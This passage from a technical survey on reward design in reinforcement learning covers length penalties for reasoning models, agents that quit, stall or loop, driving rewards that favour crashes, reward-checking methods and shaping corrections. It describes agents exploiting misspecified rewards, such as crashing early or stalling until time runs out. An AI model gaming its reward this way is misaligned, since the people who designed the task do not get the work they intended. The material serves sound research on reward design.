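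The table compares DLER with the original models and with LC-R1, a method that uses a different length penalty. Lengths are averages over five maths tests.

| Starting model | Training | MATH accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None added | 84.3% | 29.8% | 10,499 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | LC-R1 | 81.8% | 21.0% | 5,180 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 2,466 |
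| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None added | 93.6% | 55.4% | 7,747 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | LC-R1 | 90.7% | 50.2% | 3,671 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B | None added | 95.4% | 66.4% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron-8B | DLER | 95.0% | 63.5% | 2,735 |

DLER shortened the answers of both DeepSeek models by more than two thirds without reducing accuracy. But DLER also gives the models extra maths training, which may offset some harm from the cap. LC-R1 used different training data, so its lower accuracy can't be attributed to its penalty alone.

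Nemotron's cap was 6,000 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME fell by almost three points. *DLER* attributes the drop to public training problems that were too easy for such a capable model, but these figures cannot confirm that explanation.

### Leaving capped answers out of the update

A cap on answer length may exist only to save computing time. An answer cut off at the cap could have been correct with more space, so scoring it zero can penalize sound reasoning for its length. Bootstrapping at truncation would avoid this, but it requires an estimate of the unfinished answer's value, which GRPO doesn't have. *DAPO* (2025) describes a simpler solution called overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the update.

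Filtering helps most when the cap on answer length is low. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering out cut-off answers with giving them a negative reward, in training stages with rising caps. Filtering was clearly better at 8,000 tokens and slightly better at 16,000, made little difference at 24,000 and was worse at 32,000. A higher cap cuts off fewer useful answers, so negative rewards introduce less noise. The model trained without filtering also gave shorter answers.

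On a small arithmetic task, *VL Norm* (2025) found that filtering led to the longest answers of the methods it compared, probably because nothing penalized excessive length. A penalty that rose gradually near the length cap led to the shortest answers, but it seemed to limit exploration. Neither approach worked well.

In PPO, filtering can remove the incentive to finish altogether. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, compare filtering capped answers only from the updates to the model with filtering them from the critic's training as well. Let P be the probability of finishing, m the average score of finished answers and V the critic's prediction. When the model learns only from finished answers, the average update for a question is proportional to

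P·∇m + (m − V)·∇P,

where ∇ marks the direction in which a change to the model raises the quantity after it. The first term improves the answers that finish. The second makes finishing more likely if m is greater than V.

If the critic also learns only from finished answers, an accurate critic predicts V = m, so the second term disappears. Training then maximises the model's average score on finished answers, however few there are. For example, finishing 80% of answers and getting 50% of those right gives 40% correct overall. Finishing 10% and getting 90% of those right gives only 9% correct overall, but this version of the algorithm favours it because the average score on finished answers is higher.

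If the critic also learns from capped answers, which usually score lower, V falls below m and the model again has an incentive to finish. This incentive is weaker than under the original objective because the capped answers don't directly update the model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, capping answers at 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both updates, the score of finished answers rose, but almost every answer eventually hit the cap and the overall score stayed low. Without filtering, the score collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the model's updates gave the best overall score, but two of three runs collapsed in a later test of this method.

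The experiment kept the problems and scoring the same and changed only which answers each update used, so it is good evidence that leaving capped answers out of both updates can cause a model to stop finishing its answers. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern on maths problems.

### Agents that take many turns

A tool-using agent can avoid further per-turn penalties by declaring the task finished. Suppose it can either work for 20 turns for a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, or stop after one turn and earn nothing. By the quitting condition, a penalty above 0.5/19, or about 0.026 per turn, makes stopping better.

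Discounting across turns also encourages speed, and the experiments test this more directly than they test turn penalties. In a guessing game from *GEM*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find a number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, the model used fewer turns and came close to binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Discounting worked well in this game because the fastest strategy was also reliable.

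It worked badly on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent carries out requests such as changing alarms. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for each turn that brings it closer to passing the task's final checks, and adds a further reward if it passes them all. The agent can declare the task complete at any time.

When these rewards were discounted across turns, attempts became shorter and the agents failed more of the hard tasks. Results were better without discounting (γ = 1) for all three model sizes. Because the experiment varied the discount factor, it is evidence that discounting can make agents stop too soon.

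A comparison with another method, GiGPO, supports the same conclusion. GiGPO used the same progress rewards with γ = 0.95. Its largest model completed 57.0% of ordinary test tasks, compared with 75.0% for GRPO without progress rewards and 78.7% for ProCredit. GiGPO also assigns credit differently, so the discount factor may not account for the whole gap.

Discounting alone doesn't make failure better than a late success, because a positive reward stays positive however late it arrives. The lost tasks may therefore reflect a bias in learning. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 40-turn attempt receives credit for only about 14% of the final reward. If the average credit across all turns is higher, the update can discourage the opening moves of a long, successful attempt. This would fit the results, but Ma and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism.

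Agents may also stop using tools even when there is no penalty per turn. *SimpleTIR* (2025) describes maths agents that fall back on answering in a single turn. It suggests that when a long attempt fails near the end, one negative reward discourages every turn in it, including the good ones. The model would then learn to avoid taking several turns. The paper also identifies unstable updates as a possible cause of this training failure.

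Rewards for useful-looking steps could have the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for gaining information earns reward even for queries that don't advance the task, which is why ProCredit gives such queries no reward. The reward would act as a living reward, so an agent without discounting would do best to keep querying until just before the turn limit, provided it could still finish the task. Their experiments do not test whether agents learn to stall in this way.

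## How can a designer detect these incentives?

A designer can find many of these faults before training by writing down a few ways an episode could go, adding up the rewards for each, and checking whether the intended behaviour has the highest total. Five trajectories cover most of the problems described so far: succeeding, failing at once, failing late, doing nothing, and looping until time runs out.

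### A delivery robot on paper

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, −5 for hitting a wall and −0.1 for every step. A delivery or a collision ends the episode. A direct trip takes 200 steps. After 500 steps the job is over and a person fetches the parcel, so the time limit is part of the task. The staff most want the parcel delivered. They consider a robot that stands still or circles useless but harmless, and a collision the worst outcome, whenever it happens.

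| Trajectory | Steps | Order the staff want | Return, no discounting | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return with a step penalty of 0.01, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 200 | First | −10.0 | −7.31 | 8.00 |
| Stands still | 500 | Joint second | −50.0 | −9.93 | −5.00 |
| Circles until the limit | 500 | Joint second | −50.0 | −9.93 | −5.00 |
| Hits a wall at once | 5 | Joint last | −5.5 | −5.29 | −5.05 |
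| Hits a wall late | 150 | Joint last | −20.0 | −8.90 | −6.50 |

The immediate collision reveals the fault because its return of −5.5 is higher than the delivery's −10, and it is also higher at γ = 0.99. The list has to include a quick failure like this one, since a designer who compared the delivery only with a late collision or standing still would have found that delivery had the higher return and missed the fault.

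By the quitting condition, hitting the wall at step 5 is better than delivering when the penalty exceeds 15/195, or about 0.077 per step. With a penalty of 0.07, delivery is better because it returns −4, while hitting the wall returns −5.35. But standing still for all 500 steps returns −35, so if somebody has locked the door and the robot can't deliver, hitting the wall is still better than waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. If an obstacle blocks the road, the accumulated penalties for waiting can exceed the penalty for a crash. For the delivery robot, the penalty must be reduced to about 0.01 per step to make waiting better than hitting the wall.

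Here the row for circling matches the row for standing still, but it becomes useful if the designer tries to fix the original reward by adding a bonus of 1 for every step towards the destination. Delivering then returns 190, while stepping back and forth for 500 steps returns 200.

The calculation should use the time limit that the deployed robot will face. If the 500-step limit existed only in training, a robot that stood still would keep collecting penalties, and its return would be −10 at γ = 0.99 and minus infinity without discounting. It also helps to calculate returns with both the task's discount factor and the algorithm's, as the table does. If the returns are in the right order with one and the wrong order with the other, discounting is the cause.

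### Driving rewards that favour a crash over parking

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published work. They reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. For each reward function, they estimated the return of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and the return of a car that stays parked. They assumed that almost everyone would rather leave the car parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

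The returns for four of the nine show how this happens:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersections with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first task, the car earns 1 for every metre of progress. Total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 and leaving the lane before the crash subtracts 2, so driving half of a one-kilometre route yields about 500 whether or not the drive ends in a crash. In the motion-planner task, a parked car receives a penalty on every step for falling short of its desired speed, and these penalties add up to thousands. The last row uses the intersection reward from the earlier discussion of step penalties, this time for crossings with a clear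 view and a 20-second time limit. This reward function is one of the two that passed.

A successful drive has the highest return in all four rows, so a car that could always arrive safely would have no incentive to crash. The wrong order matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because it affects how much risk the car will take.

Knox and colleagues measure that risk with an indifference point, which is the probability of success at which setting out and staying parked have equal expected returns. If p is that probability, then p times the return of a successful drive plus (1 − p) times the return of a crash equals the return of staying parked. For the intersection task this is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p is about 0.83. The car should therefore set out even if it expects to crash on almost one trip in six. Since each crossing is only about 20 metres long, that means one crash for every 0.11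 kilometres driven. The strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a crash about every kilometre, which Knox and colleagues put at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (Their figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game.)

These calculations assume that the task itself has no discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. At the intersection, applying the paper's own γ of 0.99 only raises p from 0.83 to about 0.87, because a crossing takes 20 steps. The assumption matters more on longer drives. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, a discounted calculation would give almost no weight to a crash several minutes into the drive. The estimates also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but modest errors in these wouldn't reverse a comparison between 501 and 0.

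One objection is that a harsh crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. Early in training, the car correctly estimates that it is likely to crash, so it stays put and never improves. At the intersection, a car that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of −4.65 for setting out and −1 for staying put. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. With a starting penalty of 1 instead of 10, the same car's expected return for setting out would be −0.15, so it would keep practising. They argue that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on the car's current skill.

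Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, so readers of most of them could not have repeated the check. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the authors.

### Scoring a reward against people's judgements

A longer list of trajectories is harder to compare by eye. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score between −1 and 1, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs that the returns and people's judgements put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that are tied only in their returns, and Y counts pairs that are tied only in people's judgements. The score is

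(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The delivery robot's five trajectories make ten pairs. With the original reward and no discounting, P = 3, Q = 5, X = 0 and Y = 1, so the score is −2/√72, or −0.24. Lowering the step penalty to 0.01 raises the score to 0.94. It falls short of 1 because the staff regard both collisions as equally bad, but their returns differ slightly.

A reward can score well and still have a serious fault, because every pair counts equally. If a reward ranked circling just above delivery and everything else correctly, it would score about 0.71, but the policy that maximizes it would not deliver promptly. The designer should therefore also check which trajectory ranks first.

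Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people write rewards. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander so that it agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. All of them saw the return of every clip, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small, its size is very uncertain. The result suggests that people can fail to notice when returns rank clips in the wrong order, even when they can see the returns.

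People may also rank failures differently. The staff in the delivery example dislike early and late collisions equally, but other people might mind one more than the other. A designer should therefore ask people how they rank the failures instead of assuming a ranking.

A designer who has a partly trained policy can use it to generate the trajectories. *CriticHack* (2026) describes such a check for robots whose reward comes from a model that judges images. The check runs the initial policy once, for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It then sorts the attempts by outcome and compares the average reward for picking up the wrong object with the averages for successes and for all attempts. In all nine studies, the check correctly predicted whether training on the learned reward would lead to more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward. Seven of these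 predictions were made before training. The check can only score behavior that the initial policy already produces, so if the delivery robot has never circled, the designer still has to write that trajectory by hand.

### What to record during training

Some faults appear only in training, because the designer didn't foresee the trajectory that exposes them or because the learning process causes them. The return can rise even as the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Under the original reward, the delivery robot's return could climb from −50 to −5.5 while the robot learned to drive into the nearest wall. The designer therefore also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the reward, such as the share of parcels delivered.

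Plotting episode length alongside success makes quitting and stalling easier to see, but the average length can mislead. If 60% of episodes end in a collision at step 5 and 40% reach the limit at step 500, the average is 203 steps, almost the same as for a robot that delivers every parcel directly. A designer can tell these cases apart by counting how many episodes end in delivery, collision, time-out or a stop by an operator. For a language model, the categories might be correct answers, wrong answers and answers cut off at the length cap.

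No pattern in these graphs identifies a cause by itself:

| Pattern as training goes on | Incentive it would fit | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises, success falls, more episodes end early in failure | Quitting pays | The agent is too unskilled for trying to pay yet |
| Return rises, success stays low, more episodes reach the limit | Stalling pays | The agent has learned to avoid failure but hasn't found the goal |
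| Success rises and successful episodes get longer | Waiting before finishing pays | The agent now succeeds at jobs that take longer |
| Success rises, episodes get shorter, failures also rise | Hurrying pays, even at some risk | Time-outs are turning into both successes and failures as the agent explores more |
| Return and success both fall | None in particular | Learning has become unstable |

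To distinguish an incentive from a bias in learning, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded episode with the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the unwanted version earns more, the reward probably encourages it. Suppose the delivery robot waits outside the room for 100 steps before delivering. Its return is −20, and cutting out the wait raises it to −10, so the reward doesn't favour waiting. A collision at step 5 returns −5.5, and replacing it with a direct delivery lowers the return to −10, so the reward does favour the collision. The robot must be capable of the corrected behaviour, and if outcomes are random, the designer has to compare average returns over many episodes.

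This comparison needs the return as well as a measure of success. Knox and colleagues identified eight driving papers with rewards for particular ways of driving, and only three of them reported the return. In the others, readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

### Reruns that change one setting

A designer can also test a suspected cause by changing one setting and retraining, with several runs per setting because results vary by chance. For example, adding 0.09 to the delivery robot's reward on every step reduces its step penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. If collisions become rare and deliveries increase, the penalty probably caused the collisions. But the shift also changes how rewards compare with the agent's initial estimates, so the improvement may come from different exploration instead. To check, the designer can repeat the shift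 in a version where every episode has the same length and the added amount continues after a delivery or a collision. The shift then can't change which policy is best, so any remaining effect comes from how the agent learns.

Changing γ gives clearer evidence if the designer first calculates the value at which the agent's preference should switch. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at step 10 and 5 at step 100, that value is about 0.982. An agent that takes the early reward at 0.98 and the late one at 0.99 is behaving as the calculation predicts. If the designer tested only 0.9 and 0.999, the switch could also be due to less stable learning at the higher value.

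A designer can test the robot with a longer time limit in two ways. Running the trained robot for 2,000 steps without further training shows whether it is slow, delivering at step 600 or 700, or is stalling or lost. Retraining it with the longer limit shows whether the old limit affected what it learned. Standing still until the limit now brings a total penalty of 200 instead of 50, so a robot that stood still because its penalties would soon stop has a stronger reason to move. More deliveries after retraining would fit that explanation, but they could also come from a wandering robot having more time to find the room by luck.

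These reruns will not reveal a fault in the training software that is the same in every run. A designer can quickly check for such a bias with DERAIL's paired tasks, one of which rewards continuing the episode and the other ending it.

### Why good behaviour after retuning is weak evidence

Designers often watch the agent, adjust the reward when something looks wrong, and repeat until the behaviour looks right. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. The method can catch obvious failures, but it tests the reward with only one algorithm, one set of settings and one length of training. A reward that makes quitting optimal can look fine until the agent learns to end the episode by failing. Designers also tend to train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent time to learn this.

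Knox and colleagues accept retuning in two cases. A designer may adjust separate rewards that exist only as hints for learning, or change the main reward after the agent's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the task.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant chose an algorithm and its settings, and set a reward for each of the four combinations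 of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each reward the experts submitted, so poor learning could not affect the result. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. In the harder version of the task, where food and water were as far apart as possible, only 47% did.

One expert's reward function gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the harder layout, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, so giving up a steady 0.5 is often not worthwhile. Another expert's reward made it best to drink forever. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent can't gain by ending one early or prolonging it, but it can still stall within the episode. Calculating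 by hand the total reward for staying at the water would have exposed both faults. But in their spoken comments, only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate, while 83% weighed up how good each state was.

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm but works badly with others. They retrained agents with three standard algorithms on every reward that each expert had tried. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, gave an average of at least four more steps without hunger per episode than their final choice. That is a fairly low threshold, since each episode had 200 steps. Some differences were much larger. With the same version of deep Q-learning, one expert's rejected reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode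 and the submitted one gave 0.2.

A larger experiment with no human participants produced a similar result. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning did with each, once at γ = 0.99 and once at γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With one reward function, the agent spent 2 to 10 steps per episode without hunger at γ = 0.99 and 43 to 51 at γ = 0.8. Because results can change greatly with γ for many reasons, a rerun at a different γ means little unless it tests a prediction. Both experiments used a single gridworld, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks.

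People without technical training may be better at reading rewards than these results suggest. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, to watch a robot or a self-driving car carry out three tasks. They then specified each behaviour both by listing the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and by giving points for actions (a reward function). They got 47% of the reward functions right and 18% of the goals. Many listed facts that were true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In a small follow-up, new videos showed when facts stopped being true, and scores rose to 67% for rewards and 73% for goals.

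Another 15 people saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 91% of the time when the specification used rewards and 93% when it used goals. This task resembles comparing written trajectories, so domain experts could probably help with that check. However, every action in these tasks had a predictable result and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so Rani and colleagues did not test whether people notice that a small reward, collected repeatedly, can outweigh a large one at the end.

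## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

When a reward favours the wrong behaviour, the most direct correction is to change the reward for each way an episode can end. Other corrections change the intermediate rewards that guide the agent, the length of its episodes, or the way the algorithm estimates value. A few of these provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the rest replace one incentive with another, which may still be an improvement.

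### Setting the value of every ending

In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reduce the use of compute-intensive simulations when searching for good settings for a simulated system, such as the position of an antenna in a room. A small neural network imitates the simulator near the current settings and suggests improvements. On each step, the agent either relies on the network as it is or calls the simulator again to retrain it. The episode ends when the settings reach a target quality, after 1,000 steps, or when the agent reaches its limit of L simulator calls, normally 50.

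The agent received −1 for each call to the simulator and 0 for any other step, without discounting. It could get the highest possible return, 0, by never calling the simulator, even if it never reached the target. Bakker and colleagues therefore added a final penalty of (L − l) + 1 to every unfinished episode, where l is the number of calls made. The return of an unfinished episode is then −l − (L − l) − 1 = −L − 1, whatever the agent did.

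| Episode | Calls | Return without the charge | Return with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target early | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Reaches the target with the last call | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Never calls and runs out of time | 0 | 0 | −51 |
| Uses the whole budget and misses the target | 50 | −50 | −51 |

With the penalty, every finished episode earns more total reward than every unfinished one. The trained agents placed the antenna with 7 or 8 calls, compared with 23 for an earlier method. That result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect from the rest of the system, so the argument for the penalty depends on the reward calculation.

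The charge ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain, but the agent can still gamble. If 15 calls always reach the target and 10 calls reach it nine times in ten, the careful plan returns −15 and the gamble returns −9 − 5.1 = −14.1 on average. The agent therefore takes a 10% risk of failure to save five calls. The charge is also the same however close the agent comes to the target. When the target is out of reach, the agent has no reason to save calls, because it will get −51 anyway.

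The same idea repairs the delivery robot's original reward, under which hitting a wall at once beat delivering the parcel. Suppose a collision also costs 0.1 for each step left until the limit of 500, so that crashing no longer saves any step penalties. An early or a late collision then returns −55, standing still or circling returns −50, and delivering returns −10. This is exactly the order the staff wanted. (With discounting, the charge would be the discounted sum of the remaining penalties.)

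But the robot would now take wild risks. Standing still costs 50 and crashing only 5 more, so setting out is better if the robot delivers more than 11% of the time and crashes otherwise. Raising the penalty for a collision makes it more careful:

| Return for any collision | Delivery rate above which setting out beats standing still |
|---|---|
| −55 | 11% |
| −500 | 92% |
| −4,010 | 99% |

A high failure penalty can therefore produce an agent that will not act. Under the middle row, a beginner that delivers half the time has an expected return of −255 if it sets out and −50 if it stands still, so it stands still and gets no practice. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually, and either would help here too. Neither helps if the building is so crowded that even the best robot delivers only 95% of the time, because standing still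 is then the optimal policy under the last row. The designer then has to decide whether a 5% collision rate is acceptable.

### Keeping hints apart from the task

Returns are easier to check when they measure something simple, such as minus the time taken or the probability of success. But an untrained agent learns very little from a reward given only for success, so designers add extra rewards to guide it. These are safest when kept in a separate function that cannot change which policy is best.

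Potential-based shaping, whose hint for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), provides such a function. The potential Φ is usually a rough estimate of how promising a state is. In an episode that passes through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, the discounted hints are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ₀ for every policy that ends the episode. The agent cannot affect Φ₀, the potential of the starting state, because it doesn't choose where it starts.

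The agent therefore gains nothing from a loop. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the undiscounted case, where the hints around any cycle must sum to zero. With discounting, the hints cancel out later. At γ = 0.99, the hints in a two-step loop from a state with potential 5 sum to about −0.1. The agent recovers this 0.1 because the loop delays the final hint, which takes away its remaining potential, by two steps, so that hint is discounted more.

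Ng and colleagues proved that hints of this form never change the optimal policy and that no other form is safe in every task. They traced several well-known faults in reward shaping to other kinds of hints. Another kind of hint may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know how that task works to be sure.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based hints makes the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start out higher by the potential Φ. The hints therefore affect only the learning process and cannot repair a bad objective. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if the original reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal to another ending, potential-based hints cannot supply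 one.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how nonzero potentials at terminal states can make an agent prefer the wrong exit. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can take one of two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second exit is better, but with shaping rewards the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both exits' potentials to zero makes the agent prefer the second.

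Grześ had earlier proposed making the last hint zero instead. That fails because the designer can move the same potentials one step back, to the states just before the exits. The agent then collects nearly 1,000 in hints on the way to the worse exit, and no later hint cancels them.

However, setting the potential to zero at the end can mislead a robot that has just started learning. Suppose the delivery robot's potential rises by 0.05 per step, from 0 at the start to 9.95 just before the destination. Without discounting, and ignoring the step penalty, each step forward earns a hint of 0.05 and the delivery earns 10 − 9.95 = 0.05. If the designer makes the hints twenty times larger so that they stand out, the last step earns 10 − 199 = −189. Delivery is still part of the best policy, because the robot has collected 199 on the way. But a robot whose estimates start at zero receives a large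 penalty when it delivers, and may then avoid the destination for a long time.

Müller and Kudenko derive a limit that avoids this. If ordinary steps earn nothing and all estimates start at zero, potentials next to the goal should lie between zero and the reward for reaching it. Even within this limit, discounting gives the robot a negative hint for each correct step in the second half of the route. At γ = 0.99, the hint for a step that raises the potential from Φ to Φ + 0.05 is 0.99(Φ + 0.05) − Φ, which is negative once Φ exceeds 4.95.

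Starting estimates matter even when the shaping potentials are perfect. Müller and Kudenko tested a 25-by-25 gridworld in which the potential of each state was its true optimal value. When every estimate started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took longer to become consistent, and 0.01 worked best. Starting at 1 forced the agent to try every action before it could recognise the good ones, while starting at −1 tended to make it repeat whatever it had tried first.

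Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. This suits an algorithm that counts no reward after the time limit. An algorithm that bootstraps there should keep the ordinary potential, because hints lower its estimate of every state by that state's potential. If the next state is worth 9 without hints and has a potential of 8, the algorithm estimates it at 1. The last hint normally adds back the other 8, which would be lost if the potential were set to zero.

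### Taking length out of the agent's control

A designer can keep a constant added to every reward from affecting the agent's incentives by making all episodes the same length, as long as the extra steps also include the constant. Padding short episodes with zero-reward steps does not help, because it leaves their returns unchanged.

This removes both the danger and the benefit of a step penalty. If the delivery robot keeps losing 0.1 per step until step 500 even after delivering the parcel, it has no incentive to hurry. The designer can stop the penalty after a delivery but continue it after a collision, which amounts to the collision charge described above. Someone must then again decide which endings are successes.

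The main drawback of fixed-length episodes is wasted experience. If a robot early in training falls after 50 steps on average, 10 million simulated steps give it 200,000 attempts when each fall ends the episode, but only 10,000 when every episode runs for 1,000 steps. In the second case, the robot is on the ground in 95% of the data. Those steps are useful if the trained robot will have to get up by itself, but nearly worthless if somebody will pick it up.

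Continuing in an absorbing state avoids most of this extra computation, since the software can add the imaginary steps without running the simulator. But the designer must choose the reward in that state or, as in imitation learning, have the algorithm learn it. With a single absorbing state, the same reward also follows every ending.

### Clipping negative totals to zero

A legged robot that receives many penalties may learn to fall early, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. Some training code prevents this by adding up all the rewards and penalties for a step and replacing a negative total with zero, so that continuing is never worth less than falling. LeggedGym-Ex, one such framework, includes this step in its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions* and turns on its positive-rewards setting by default.

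Clipping also erases the differences between steps with negative totals. A robot might have a total of −3 per step when it shakes violently and −0.5 when it shakes slightly, but it receives 0 in both cases, so it gains nothing by reducing the shaking from violent to slight. Falling is also worth 0, so the robot has no incentive to end the episode early, but nothing rewards it for improving until some of its steps earn a positive total.

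A more serious problem is that clipping each step separately can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a smooth gait earns 0.2 on every step, while a jerky one alternates between 1 for a lunge and −1 for a hard landing, which averages 0. Clipping raises the −1 to 0, so the jerky gait now averages 0.5 and the robot learns to lunge. Clipping can also remove a penalty for falling, unless the designer adds that penalty afterwards. Because rewards can no longer be negative, a robot whose task ends at a goal may put off reaching it.

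### Deliberately low values after an ending

The method with which Kobayashi rescued his double pendulum and his swinging robot changes the algorithm's target instead of the reward. After a true ending, the usual target is the last reward r alone. Kobayashi uses

r + γV(s′) − U,

where U is never negative, so an ending always looks worse than carrying on from the same state would. U is small when the situation appears steady, meaning that V(s), V(s′) and r/(1−γ), the value of receiving the latest reward forever, are close together.

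For example, suppose γ is 0.99, the latest reward is −1, the current state has an estimated value of −50, and the state after a fall has an estimated value of −60. With Kobayashi's settings, U is about 7.4 and the target is −67.8. The usual target of −1 would make falling look far better than continuing, which has an estimated value of −50.

When rewards are positive, the method can discourage falls less strongly than the usual rule does. With a reward of 1 and value estimates of 80 before the fall and 40 after it, the target is about 33 instead of 1, which still discourages the agent from falling.

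Kobayashi's method did worse where the usual terminal value of zero caused no problem. In MuJoCo's version of Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target, agents trained on negative rewards with the PPO version scored −11.4 on average with lowered terminal values and −8.6 with the usual zero. Kobayashi attributes such delays in learning to too much exploration. He also tried ignoring the endings, and this worked well in several simulations with the SAC version. The same approach failed on the real robot, which kept overloading its motors because nothing in its reward or its targets distinguished an overload from an ordinary step.

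There is no proof that lowered values preserve the task, and they can create an incentive to stall. They also make successful endings, not just failures, look worse than continuing, so an agent may keep searching after it has found the goal. Kobayashi considers this less serious than learning to fail, and suggests choosing which endings the method should apply to. A designer who can make that choice could also write an explicit penalty for failure, which is easier to check by hand. The method also relies on V(s′), the estimated value of a state from which the agent never acts.

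### Shortening the future gradually

Robots often have to respect limits, for example on force or speed. According to *CaT* (2024), designers of legged robots usually enforce these limits through reward functions with many terms, which are laborious to tune and do not guarantee compliance. Ending the episode at each violation is simpler, but an untrained policy may break a limit on nearly every step and never get past the start of an episode.

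In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) reduce current and future reward more for larger violations. They multiply both the current reward and the discount factor by a continuation factor α = e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strictness. At λ = 0.2, a violation of 1 gives α = 0.82, so an agent that expects 50 in future reward loses about 9 of it. A violation of 5 gives α = 0.37 and a loss of about 32. In one version, the simulation continues after a violation, so the agent still gathers experience.

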